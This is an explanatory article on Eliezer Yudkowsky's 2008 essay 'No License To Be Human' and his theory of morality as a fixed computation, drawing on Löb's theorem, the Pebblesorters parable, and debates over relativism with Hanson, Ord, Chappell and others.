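# "No License To Be Human": Yudkowsky on why morality is not whatever humans want

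## The 2008 essay and the theory of morality behind it

"No License To Be Human" is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that the word "right" names a particular subject matter, much as "prime" names a property of numbers. On this view, human approval never makes an act right, and there is no "license" of the kind the title mentions, meaning a general justification of the form "this is right because humans do it".

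Yudkowsky published the essay on 20 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic mistakes in human thinking. The Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry lists him and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as the blog's main contributors. He was posting almost daily at the time. In the index at GreaterWrong (2008), a site that carries his archive, the essay comes between "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself" of 19 August and "Invisible Frameworks" of 22 August. In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008), he used a result from mathematical logic to warn against believing something just because you think it. In "Invisible Frameworks", he argued that people who consider changing their morals can only do so by standards they already hold.

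These posts belong to a series on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Given the ethical question of whether it is wrong to break a promise in order to spare a friend, someone doing metaethics asks what "wrong" means and what sort of fact could settle the question. Yudkowsky gave his answer in *The Meaning of Right* (29 July 2008), three weeks before "No License To Be Human", and the later essay makes little sense without it.

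### "Right" as the name of a computation

Yudkowsky begins by observing that an action can be right because of what it causes. Suppose a train is bearing down on a child, and it is right to flip a switch that will stop the train. Then it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. People can justify each step by the next one, and flipping the switch by the child's survival, but this doesn't explain why the child should live. Some people point to a further result, such as that the child may grow up to be a scientist or a trading partner, but one can ask why that matters too. A general rule that children should live has the same problem, since one can ask where the rule came from. If every "should" depends on another "should", it is hard to see how any of them got started.

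Yudkowsky's solution is to ask what a brain is doing when it labels something "right". He describes a small planning machine whose only job is to save children. It searches forward from its available actions, marking every situation it could reach, and backward from situations in which the child lives, marking everything that leads there. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. For this machine, "should" would mean only "leads to the child living". In humans, he holds, the word stands for what he calls a "huge blob of a computation", which includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more.

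Yudkowsky includes in that computation both what a person values now and the arguments that would change the person's mind. His standard example is slavery. People once saw nothing wrong in enslaving defeated enemies, and their descendants came to think this a moral error. Because the arguments are included, a person's present values only approximate the morality that person would hold after hearing all of them. He adds that this works only as far as such an extrapolation is coherent, and in a later exchange he conceded that people might reach different moral views depending on the order in which they heard the arguments.

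Yudkowsky thinks that something a brain computes can also be a fact. He asks the reader to imagine a mind that automatically labels any group of objects with its remainder after division by five, so that seventeen objects would look "2-ish" to it. Unlike electric charge, the remainder is not a physical ingredient of the objects, but anyone who says it is 3 is mistaken. He takes rightness to be a property of this sort. The comparison shows that moral claims could be true without any special moral substance in the world. It is less helpful on the question of whose computation is at issue, because nobody disagrees about what division by five is.

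Yudkowsky uses the same idea to reply to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that whatever property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big computation" are two labels for the same thing, and that nobody can put that thing into words. If someone did write out the contents of "good" in the question "why is happiness good?", they would be asking why happiness matches a list that includes happiness. He compares this to asking why 4 equals 4, whereas an ordinary moral question is more like asking why 2 + 2 equals 4. This explains how Moore's question could feel open even if the theory were true, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

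### One act under two functions

The theory's central technical device comes from an earlier post, *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (27 June 2008). In it, Yudkowsky discusses Fred, a pulp magazine illustrator who draws a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman because he assumes that anyone, even a monster, can see how attractive she is. Fred treats attractiveness as a one-place function, Sexiness(entity), but it is a two-place function, Sexiness(admirer, entity), because it depends on the admirer as well as the person admired.

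Sexiness can still legitimately be treated as a one-place function, however. We can give the standard Fred actually uses its own name, say Sexiness_20934, and call the monster's standard Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's standard and 0.01 on the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree on both numbers, since neither function mentions Fred or the monster. Programmers call the general technique currying. For example, giving an addition function only the first of its two numbers, say 2, produces a new function that adds 2 to any number, turning 3 into 5.

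The same distinction applies to morality. Suppose somebody slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people, and he considers killing a stranger. The two-place function, Right(person, act), evaluates the act by whatever standard the person currently uses. The one-place function, Right(act), has a standard built in and doesn't take a person as an input.

| Is it right to kill the stranger? | Before the pill | After the pill |
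|---|---|---|
| Right(person, act) | No | Yes |
| Right(act) | No | No |

Yudkowsky holds that "right" means the one-place function. The pill changes him, but he is not an input to that function, so killing would still be wrong even if he came to think it was right. He might well kill someone, but then, as he puts it, something other than morality would be controlling his actions. He also rejects the idea that killing stays wrong only because he is judging the imagined case with his present brain, since he never meant "what my future self wants" by "right".

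The pill case is strong evidence about how people use the word, since hardly anyone would say that the drug had made murder acceptable. But it doesn't show whether all speakers have the same function in mind. A function made by currying also has somebody's standard built into it, which is why several readers called the theory relativism.

### Two attempts at a summary

In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Hanson asked for a short statement of the position, saying that even people who write long books owe their readers one. He also found the clause about arguments that would sway us ambiguous. It could mean arguments that would lead us to act accordingly, in which case morality would be what we would want if we had thought everything through. It could also mean arguments that would only lead us to call an act "moral", whether or not we went on to do it. Hanson pointed out that, on this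 second reading, Yudkowsky had yet to explain what we would be agreeing to. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory needed a summary and said he preferred to write first and summarize afterward.

The philosopher Toby Ord then tried to write the missing sentence, proposing that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. This is close to Hanson's reading about action. Yudkowsky rejected Ord's proposal in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (8 August 2008). The phrase "fixed computation", now a convenient name for the theory, comes from the title of that post. It does not appear in "No License To Be Human", and in the body of the August 8 post Yudkowsky writes instead of "a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework".

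Yudkowsky explains what he means by "fixed" with two calculators. An ordinary calculator, when someone presses 2, + and 3, works out what 2 + 3 is, and it can get this wrong. Now imagine a calculator that works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys. Whatever number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that a person asking what is right resembles the ordinary calculator. If the question were "what will I decide to do?", every decision would be right by default, and no one could make a moral mistake. On his account, "I should X" means that X answers a definite question, which is roughly what will save my people, how we can all have more fun, and around a thousand other things. This also gives Hanson a kind of answer, since people who agree that an act is moral are agreeing that it answers that question.

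Ord was not satisfied. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value the sum of everyone's pleasure if she heard certain arguments, and asked which of the two her moral question is about. Yudkowsky replied that her starting question contains both her present concern and her responsiveness to arguments, and that "should", in its ordinary use, is best taken to refer to where these lead, which is probably the sum of everyone's pleasure. This is quite close to Ord's summary, which he had rejected, but they still differ on the starting point. If a machine reprogrammed Mary's brain against her will, Ord's summary, read literally, would follow her new desires wherever they led. Yudkowsky would say that someone had harmed her and that her actions no longer came from "should".

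This raises the question of which changes count as moral progress. Yudkowsky said that learning a fact counts but being drugged does not. He admitted that this is itself a moral judgment, which a person makes from inside the framework in question. The reasoning is circular, but he does not think anyone can avoid that, since a mind with no standards could not judge between standards.

### What nobody can write down, and what no argument can do

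Yudkowsky never spells out the computation because, he argues, nobody could. It is too large, and the people who use it do not know what it contains, just as they could not list the neurons in their heads. He acknowledges that the theory therefore cannot settle moral disputes unless someone builds a machine that can work out the computation. Without one, people will have to argue as they did before.

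If a man says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition, then in Yudkowsky's terms he has mentioned an intuition, as a psychologist might, without giving any reason to obey it. The proper response is an ordinary moral argument, such as that the marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. Yudkowsky holds that there is no general rule that people should follow their intuitions or do what evolution shaped them to do.

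The lack of a specification is still a weakness in the theory. A reader, Andy Wood, asked what basis any person or group could have for claiming to be closer to the one-place function than anyone else. Without a specification, the only way to answer is to judge their arguments by the same unwritten standard.

Yudkowsky also does not promise that arguments will always bring people to agree, let alone all possible minds. He gave his reasons in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (26 June 2008). Descriptions of a trillion bits or less could specify about two to the trillionth power minds, so a claim that all of them accept some argument has that many chances to be false. This count is only suggestive, and his physical argument is stronger. If one system responds to an argument by setting a transistor to +3 volts, which registers assent, an engineer could build a nearly identical system that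 sets the same transistor to −3 volts. Whether an argument is compelling therefore depends on both the argument and the mind that processes it. Denying that such a system is a mind does not answer this point, since, as Yudkowsky remarks in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, anyone can exclude dissenters by definition.

The fact that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind does not make morality arbitrary. No argument in arithmetic would persuade every possible mind either, and that does not make arithmetic arbitrary. Yudkowsky gives an example from probability, in which someone has drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel. A standard rule puts the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7, but a mind that began with odd enough assumptions about the barrel could follow the laws of probability without error and arrive at 2/7. A later post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments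 in Math or Science*, makes the same point against people who had cited the lack of universally compelling moral arguments as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

Yudkowsky's theory lets him hold both that killing would stay wrong whatever anyone wanted and that some minds would never be moved by hearing so. In *The Meaning of Right*, three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. The other two may never persuade him, but Yudkowsky thinks the fair division is still a third each, because "fair" never meant "what everyone thinks is fair". He expects a good deal of agreement among people with ordinary human brains, given enough facts and time to think, but none from an AI that wanted only to maximize the number of paperclips.

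Yudkowsky invented the Pebblesorters for *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (10 August 2008). They are an alien species that cares only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles, though they cannot say what makes a heap correct. They scatter heaps of 91 (7 × 13) with some regret, and they once fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

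## Why being consistent or being human does not make an act right

In "No License To Be Human", Yudkowsky comes to the Pebblesorters only after a case from mathematical logic and a case about ordinary belief. In order, his argument is roughly this:

1. It is one thing to accept particular proofs, another to accept that a given system proves only truths, and another again to build a system with an axiom saying that this very system proves only truths. The last of these ends in contradiction.
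2. A mind whose beliefs and methods all support one another can still be wrong about the world.
3. In the same way, a mind can examine its own moral standard and endorse it without thereby making anything right.
4. A good argument that an act is right cites something like a life saved. It does not cite the fact that humans approve of saving lives.
5. So neither consistency nor being human is a license.

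### Three systems of arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Nobody has found a false statement that PA proves, so it is tempting to add an axiom saying that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. This gives a stronger system, PA+1. For example, PA+1 proves that PA never proves 0 = 1, since otherwise 0 = 1 would be true. Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this about itself unless it is inconsistent.

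Self-PA looks almost the same. It has the axioms of PA and a further axiom saying that Self-PA is sound. But PA+1 relies on a system that mathematicians have used for more than a century, whereas Self-PA relies on a new one that nobody has tested, and this new one turns out to be worthless. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. If a system of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering a question about sentences that assert their own provability. Applied to Self-PA, the theorem gives a contradiction in three lines:

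1. For every statement P, Self-PA proves "if Self-PA proves P, then P".
2. So Self-PA proves "if Self-PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
3. By Löb's theorem, Self-PA proves 0 = 1.

The theorem has a short proof. Let □P mean "P is provable", and suppose that a system proves □P → P. A method of Gödel's lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, so L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". If L is provable, then so are □L → P and □L, and therefore P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. With □P → P, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. The system therefore proves L, and so it also proves □L. From □L and □L → P, it proves P.

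A reader of *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* asked whether a system like Self-PA could be written down rigorously, since its axiom refers to the system containing it. Another reader replied that the same method of Gödel's yields a sentence Φ equivalent to "PA together with Φ is consistent". Adding Φ to PA gives a system that proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem any such system is inconsistent. So even adding a claim of consistency, which is much weaker than full soundness, makes the system inconsistent.

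The reason PA+1 escapes is less obvious. A puzzle in Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an illustrated proof he posted three days before the essay, helps explain it. By a standard rule of logic, if assuming H lets us prove F, then "if H, then F" is a theorem. Löb's theorem seems to take us from □C → C to C, so (□C → C) → C should be a theorem for every C. But then every unprovable statement would be true, so 2 = 1 would be true because nobody can prove it.

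The mistake is to treat an assumption as if PA had proved it. At one step, Löb's proof goes from deriving a sentence to claiming that PA proves it. This is valid only if the derivation used nothing beyond PA. PA+1 is safe for the same reason. Its axiom "if PA proves C, then C" goes beyond PA, so the proof fails at that step.

### Three moral reasoners

Yudkowsky brought all this into a series on ethics because his readers kept missing the distinction between doing what is right and doing what humans do, or doing as one pleases. In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, he complained that none of his explanations had made it clear. He suspected that the distinction came easily to him only because he had practiced on systems like these. He also added a third calculator to his earlier two. It works out what the ordinary calculator will display, perhaps by tracing its transistors.

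| System | What it adds to PA | Calculator | Moral reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Nothing | Works out 2 + 3 | Finds particular arguments persuasive, such as "the child will die unless you flip the switch" |
| PA+1 | PA is sound | Works out what the ordinary calculator will display | Also trusts arguments of that specific kind |
| Self-PA | Self-PA is sound | Works out what it will itself display | Holds that whatever he concludes is right because he concludes it |

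The reasoner in the middle row is in a respectable position, and arguably anyone who accepts a theory ought to take the same step. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a formal account of what people commit themselves to when they accept a mathematical theory. On that account, they are committed to at least a version of the claim that what the theory proves is true. But someone who goes from PA to PA+1 can ask why anyone should trust PA+1, and answering in the same way requires another system. Yudkowsky thinks humans are too reflective to avoid this question.

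Löb's theorem does not refute the reasoner in the bottom row, though. A man who thinks that his conclusions are right because he reaches them need not conclude that everything is right. He might conclude all his life that he should be kind, and never contradict himself. But if he had concluded that he should be cruel, he would have had exactly the same justification. The calculator that predicts its own display has this fault too, which is different from proving 0 = 1.

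The theorem could in principle apply outside arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its general form first appeared in a 1963 paper by the logician Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic. But the theorem applies to a reasoner only if his conclusions behave like proofs. He must draw the logical consequences of everything he concludes, and whenever he concludes something, he must also conclude that he has done so. Actual people fall far short of these conditions, but *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief assume them for idealized agents. These logics become inconsistent once the agents can consider self-referential sentences, and the paper offers weaker ones that avoid the problem. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) derives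 a similar result for decision policies. A policy that leads to the verdict "if I accepted this claim, it would be correct" also leads to accepting the claim, and somebody could exploit this with a harmful claim that comes true once accepted.

There is a further gap between the theorem and the moral claim. Under an axiom of soundness, P is true if the system proves it, whereas a license would make P true because the system proves it. Read as advice to people, Löb's theorem means that they shouldn't assume their own judgment is perfectly reliable. That is good advice, but someone could follow it and still think that human approval makes acts right. Yudkowsky seems aware of the limits. He called the link an analogy and said the distinction was important "even if Löb turns out not to apply directly", and in the essay he again treats the parallel as inexact. The logic illustrates the difference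 between using a standard and vouching for oneself, but it doesn't prove anything about morality.

### Five maps and the Anti-Inductors

Yudkowsky next gives an example about belief. If five people explore a city and each draws a street map, we should expect the maps to roughly agree, because they show the same city. But someone could also sit at home with the blinds closed, draw a map of imaginary streets, and make four copies. These five maps would agree perfectly, probably better than the explorers' maps do, and all of them would be wrong. Maps can therefore be consistent without being accurate, although accurate maps must be consistent with one another. The explorers' agreement is evidence of accuracy only because they each looked at the streets independently.

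He applies this to reflective coherence, the state of a mind that examines its own standards and still endorses them. Most people rely on induction, expecting the future to resemble the past. If asked why, they would probably say that it has usually worked before, which is itself an inductive argument. A hypothetical group, the Anti-Inductors, expects the future to be unlike the past. Because the sun has risen every morning so far, they expect it not to rise tomorrow. When someone points out that their method has always failed, they reply that this is a good reason to expect it to work next time. They can defend their method by its own standard, just as we can defend ours, but they are still wrong about the sun.

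It is easy to be an Anti-Inductor in a small domain, but it is not clear that a mind could be one about everything. Suppose you know that a barrel held five red balls and five white ones, and that nobody puts balls back. After four red draws and one white, the chance of another red is only 1/5, so a run of reds is a reason to expect white. But this reasoning depends on knowledge about the barrel that you did not get by anti-induction. Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that the general version was coherent, and one asked whether an irregular universe would have to be regularly irregular. A complete Anti-Inductor would presumably also distrust its memory because it had been accurate before, and it is hard to see what it could then reason from. The argument does not depend much on whether such a mind is possible, because the example of the copied maps makes the same point without this difficulty.

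Consistency is still useful to a mind that starts out roughly right. If two maps put a bridge in different places, at least one of them is wrong, and an ordinary person can go and look. But an Anti-Inductor who sees the bridge on Monday will expect it to be gone on Tuesday. Checking beliefs against each other therefore improves them only if the checking methods are already fairly good. Yudkowsky admits that this applies to him too, since he uses induction when he judges that induction works. He has not been able to show that this is inconsistent, and he suspects it may be valid, but he rejects the idea that induction is correct because it supports itself.

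This is the most secure step in the essay. The maps are a counterexample to the claim that consistency guarantees truth, and the counterexample holds whatever moral words mean.

### A heap of 91 pebbles

In *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a leader named Biko builds a heap of 91 pebbles and proclaims it correct, and his followers build many more. The mistake is understandable because 91 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so it passes the quickest tests for being prime. The Pebblesorters took a few centuries to conclude that 91 was incorrect. The error about 1957 was even harder to find, because that number's smallest divisor above 1 is 19.

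Suppose one Pebblesorter defends Biko's heap and another wants to change his mind. She can show him that 91 = 7 × 13 by arranging the pebbles in 13 rows of 7 with none left over. Telling him that Pebblesorters disapprove of 91 wouldn't help, since in Biko's day they approved of it. If their approval made heaps correct, then 91 was correct until opinion turned against it, and nobody discovered a mistake. The parable's Heap Relativists, a school of philosophers, say something like this. They deny that there has been any progress in pebble-sorting, and when someone objects "But… 13!", they call this one more convention. They are mistaken, because 91 pebbles can be arranged in 13 rows of 7 no matter who counts them.

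The Pebblesorters do all this without knowing that their subject is prime numbers. One reader of the parable missed this too, until another comment mentioned it. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can argue well by a standard they cannot state, though the Pebblesorters' standard, unlike the human one, is short enough for a reader to state.

Yudkowsky next claims that humans and Pebblesorters do not disagree. Two people disagree when one asserts what the other denies. A human and a Pebblesorter will both say that 91 isn't prime. Now suppose that someone can rescue a child only by knocking over a heap of 89 pebbles, a prime number. The human says the rescue is right. A well-informed Pebblesorter can agree that it is right, in the human sense of the word, and the human can agree that it destroys a prime heap. They agree on every fact but want different things to happen, so they may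 well fight even though neither has to be wrong about anything.

### Why he refuses "h-right"

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky should therefore say "h-right" for right by human standards and "p-right" for what the Pebblesorters care about. He rejects these labels because they suggest that rightness is one general thing with a human and a Pebblesorter variety. In his view, humans and Pebblesorters are concerned with unrelated subjects. The Pebblesorters are asking which heaps are prime, and we can call a heap "prime" without mentioning that Pebblesorters care about it.

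The label "h-right" is also ambiguous. It could name the fixed standard that humans happen to use, in which case the "h" only indicates who uses it. The dispute would then be mostly about words, and Yudkowsky could accept the label without changing his theory. But "h-right" could also mean whatever humans approve of. Then humans as a group could not be mistaken about it, and if they all came to enjoy cruelty, cruelty would be h-right. Yudkowsky wants to exclude this second meaning, but the label makes it easy to slide into it from the first, a problem the one-place function avoids.

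When somebody asks Yudkowsky why it is right to pull a child off the tracks, he answers that the child will otherwise die. He might add that she has a life ahead of her and people who love her. He will not add that he is human and that this is what humans do, because humans also do many terrible things, and if being human made an act right, it would make those right too. Similarly, the Pebblesorter's argument stops at 7 × 13 and doesn't mention Pebblesorters. This seems right as a description of how people argue, at least when they argue well, but it leaves open why a child's life should count as a reason. Yudkowsky thinks that any answer would have to use the same standard again, as a proof in PA has to use PA.

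Yudkowsky still describes being human as a moral gift. Natural selection could have produced creatures that cared only about heaps of pebbles, but it produced some that care whether children live. Judged by what is right, this was very good luck, since otherwise nobody here would be trying to do what is right. The gift explains how we came to care about such things, but it does not make them right. Similarly, someone can be grateful to the teacher who taught her arithmetic without thinking that 7 × 13 is 91 because the teacher said so. Our gratitude for being human does rely on the moral standard that came with it, and a Pebblesorter could be just as thankful for its love of primes.

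### Being wrong and caring about something else

A commenter on the essay asked whether the case about belief and the case about morality are alike. The Anti-Inductors are wrong about the world, since they expect the sun not to rise and it does. But the Pebblesorters don't have to be wrong about anything. They can know that the child will die, that her death would be bad in the human sense, and that 89 is prime, and they will still protect the heap.

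This is a good objection, and Yudkowsky's own theory supports it. If "right" and "prime" are different subjects, the Pebblesorters' standard is a good map of primeness rather than a bad map of rightness. A reader in a later discussion made the related point that we can test physical claims by observation but cannot observe the morality of an act. This difference alone is not decisive, because nobody observes that 89 is prime either. But mathematicians have an agreed method for proving it, and there is no such method for the unwritten standard that "right" is supposed to name.

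The argument about belief therefore doesn't carry over directly to morality. Consistent maps can still be wrong because there is a city they can misrepresent. But to conclude that consistency doesn't make the Pebblesorters' acts right, we must already accept that "right" names one particular subject, so that a mind with a different standard isn't trying to answer our question. *The Meaning of Right* proposes that theory, and the comparison with Anti-Inductors gives no independent support for it.

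A more modest argument still holds. Humans and Pebblesorters could each examine their own standards, make no mistakes, and endorse them, yet humans would save the child and Pebblesorters would leave her. If endorsing one's own standard were enough to make an act right, both saving her and leaving her would be right. Few people would accept that about the same situation, unless they thought that "right" meant something different for each species.

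## Is the theory a form of moral relativism?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought that his theory gave "right" a different meaning for each species, which would make him a relativist. He has always denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists in metaethics hold that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group, rather than absolute. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another, without being true or false in itself. When the standard belongs to one person, philosophers often call the view subjectivism. They also distinguish agent relativists, who judge people by those people's own standards, from appraiser relativists, who judge by the standards of whoever makes the judgment.

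### If everyone took the murder pill

In a case from the comments on "No License To Be Human", everyone takes the pill that Yudkowsky had imagined taking himself, which makes murder seem right. Someone who thinks an act is right whenever humans approve of it would have to conclude that murder has become right, because the altered humans approve of it. Yudkowsky judges by the unaltered standard, the one he means by "right" today, and concludes that murder is still wrong and that humans no longer care whether it is.

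The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to take the pill. A man who expected the pill to make murder right could conclude that he had no reason to refuse it, since the killings it led him to commit would be acceptable. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, gives this as an example of how not to think about such a pill.

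But an appraiser relativist who has not yet taken the pill can agree with Yudkowsky that the future murders are wrong, because she judges them by her present standards. They disagree only about people who have taken the pill and say "murder is right". She thinks this is true relative to those people's standards, while he thinks they no longer mean what he means by "right". The pill example therefore counts strongly against the essay's target, the view that human approval makes acts right, but it doesn't rule out that Yudkowsky is an appraiser relativist.

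### Why this standard and not another

The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, compared Yudkowsky's position to that of an umpire whose rulebook requires him to favor the Yankees. The umpire can truthfully say he is only applying the rules. He would go on favoring the Yankees even if he became a Red Sox fan, so his standard is as fixed as Yudkowsky's. But the other team will want to know why he uses that rulebook. The comparison is a little unfair, because baseball teams have agreed to play the same game and can complain that this rulebook spoils it, whereas humans and Pebblesorters have no such agreement. Still, it shows that a fixed standard can be partial.

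Another reader wrote a Pebblesorter version of the essay's passage about being human as a moral gift. Yudkowsky can accept most of this version, as long as it uses "prime" where his uses "right". But a Pebblesorter would find it as convincing as humans find the original, so neither version gives an outsider a reason to prefer either standard.

The argument resumed in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum to which Yudkowsky and many of his readers had moved. A critic there agreed that "right" has a fixed reference, so that changing humans would not change what is right, but still accused him of chauvinism. The critic argued that there are countless other computations, and that the human one is so complex that nobody would pick it out by chance. Yudkowsky, in the critic's view, had looked at human brains and liked what he found. Pebblesorters who looked at their own brains would get the wrong answer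 by his standard, but no neutral argument could show them this, so the critic concluded that morality is relative. That inference is weak, since no argument in arithmetic would persuade every possible mind either, and this doesn't make arithmetic relative. It is harder to dismiss the question of why Yudkowsky singled out the human computation.

Yudkowsky replied, as in the essay, that human psychology helps explain why people save a baby but is not part of what makes saving the baby right. He said that if he thought it was, he would be a relativist and would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them.

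A commenter answered that relativists could agree with all of this. They call a standard a morality if it would move some agent after full reflection, whereas Yudkowsky reserves the word for the standard that in fact moves humans. So he says "morality" where they would say "the morality that humans in fact have". The commenter seems largely right, since the two sides agree about the brains, the babies and the Pebblesorters. Yudkowsky's usage fits ordinary speech better, because hardly anyone would say that wanting to eat babies could make it right. But the relativists' usage has the advantage of not assuming that all humans have the same standard, as the commenter also mentioned.

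### What "right" names, and why it names that

In 2011, the philosopher Richard Chappell made the dispute much clearer with an analysis on LessWrong that relies on two ideas from the philosophy of language. A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since somebody else might have invented them. Reference-fixing is whatever makes a word name one thing and not another. People attached the word "water" to the stuff that falls as rain and fills rivers, which is H2O. If some other liquid filled the rivers on another planet, many philosophers would say that those rivers contained no water, because filling rivers helped to fix what the word names but is not what the word means.

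Chappell took Yudkowsky to be making a similar claim about "right", that it means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as happiness and freedom. The word has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would under some suitable idealization, but the desires are not part of the meaning. If Chappell had the desires of a serial killer, murder would still be wrong, because we describe that situation in our actual language. His murderous counterpart would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" would be true.

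This explains why each side felt that the other had missed the point. Yudkowsky denied that desires are part of what "right" means, while many of his critics complained that desires determine which thing it means. Chappell saw some merit in the theory, because it implies that nobody could make an act right by first giving people a desire for it, and because it needs no mysterious moral properties. He still rejected it and gave three objections.

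Chappell thinks people can disagree fundamentally about morality. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either of their minds. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they mean different things by "right" and are not contradicting each other, which Chappell finds plainly mistaken.

The best reply is that real people are rarely in this position. If humans share most of their moral machinery, then Bob and Jane are probably disagreeing about what one huge computation outputs, as two people might disagree about the answer to a long multiplication. Chappell accepted that this allows for a good deal of disagreement, but he compared it to disagreement about the best means to a shared goal. Such disagreement would disappear between people who knew every fact and every logical consequence, but he thought that even they could disagree about what matters.

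One reader asked how such a dispute would differ from two people talking past each other. Chappell answered that both sides are trying to match a standard outside themselves. Another reader imagined an agent that wants to write the first 1,000 Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th. If someone told it that the omission was arbitrary, it would ignore them, because listening would not help it write the numbers. Chappell had never expected to persuade such agents. He claimed that an agent with very different desires could share our concept of a reason and still be mistaken about what it has reason to do. But he also said he meant "rational" in an ordinary sense that nobody can define, so readers who don't already have this concept will get little from the answer.

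As long as nobody can write down the standard that "right" names, Yudkowsky's theory makes it hard to tell whether two groups disagree about morality or are talking about different things. He holds that a computer would be wrong to translate an alien word for the value of eating babies as "morality", because the aliens are talking about something else. A commenter pointed out that one could say the same of Spaniards who disagreed with us about freedom.

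Chappell also objects that, under the theory, people can't be wrong to hold their deepest values. If "right" names whatever the speaker's deepest values favor, people can be certain that those values are right without examining them. Several readers replied that people know their own values badly. A man may be sure that he values revenge, then give it up after a long talk about where revenge leads. One of them added that Chappell's summary had left out the computation, and that nobody can foresee everything it will output. Chappell said that this missed his point, because uncertainty about the output only lets people be wrong about what their deepest values are. It doesn't explain how people who know their deepest values could still ask whether those values are right, as they seem able to do.

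Yudkowsky could repeat his answer to Moore, that the question seems open only because we cannot read the computation in our own heads. This is consistent, but it has an uncomfortable result. If a man remained cruel after considering every fact and argument, he would speak truly, in his own language, when he called his cruelty right. We could truly call it wrong in ours, but he would not be mistaken about anything.

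Chappell's remaining objection is to using desires to fix what "right" refers to. It is implausible that "right" means "what I desire", and he finds it no more plausible that "right" refers to happiness and freedom because I desire them. A reader replied that nothing else could fix the reference, because information about morality exists only in minds like ours and nobody could extract it from a Pebblesorter. Chappell answered that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory, a view associated with the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Error theorists say that moral claims are about irreducibly normative facts, and that no such facts exist, so moral claims are never true. Chappell thinks that naturalists, who do not believe in irreducible moral facts, would do better to accept error theory than to change what "right" means.

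Yudkowsky answers in Arbital that people never wanted irreducible facts from morality. If good acts carried invisible tags, nobody would think that swapping the tags around could make it good to murder a child, and it is not clear why anyone should care about the tags at all. He compares his theory to the discovery that heat is disordered motion, which did not show that nothing is hot. The comparison works only if the logical function provides most of what people wanted from morality, and Chappell's other objections are reasons to doubt that it does. But error theorists have to say it is not true that torturing children is wrong, and most people would probably rather give up irreducible facts than say that.

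### Morality as logic

Yudkowsky restated the theory in 2012, in "By Which It May Be Judged". He returned to the pie example from *The Meaning of Right*, adding a character named Xannon, who thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky still favors giving each person a third. He calls Xannon's proposal circular, like defining a number as whatever people think is a number. It only seems to make sense because everyone already has some idea of what fairness is. For Yudkowsky, the idea of equal division, like an axiom of arithmetic, indicates what the conversation is about.

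The essay also discusses a Terry Pratchett novel in which Death tells Susan to grind up the universe and find a single atom of justice. Yudkowsky thinks she should have replied that there are no numbers in the powder either, the same point he had made earlier with remainders. If a stone tablet somewhere made acts right, someone could make it good to kill babies by recarving the tablet. Since we cannot imagine any physical change that would make killing babies good, he concludes that rightness is a matter of logic, not physics.

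The argument against the tablet is good, but the conclusion about logic needs more support. Philosophers who treat "water" as rigid say that water could not have been anything but H2O, yet chemists had to discover this because it does not follow from logic. Likewise, the fact that no physical change would make murder right may show only that "right" is rigid.

Yudkowsky refused the label "rigid designation" because he took it to mean that words have an intrinsic power to refer. He said that anyone may use the sound "fair" for something else, and that he cares about fairness, not the word. A reader called Tristanhaze pointed out that philosophers mean something different by the term. "George Washington" is rigid because we use it for the same man in every situation we describe, even situations where his parents named him something else. By this definition, "fair" and "right" are rigid as Yudkowsky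 uses them. A commenter then explained how desires could fix what moral words name without being what those words are about. Yudkowsky said this all sounded good to him, though he wanted a way to put it without the notion of reference. He therefore came close to accepting Chappell's description of his theory, though not the objections to it.

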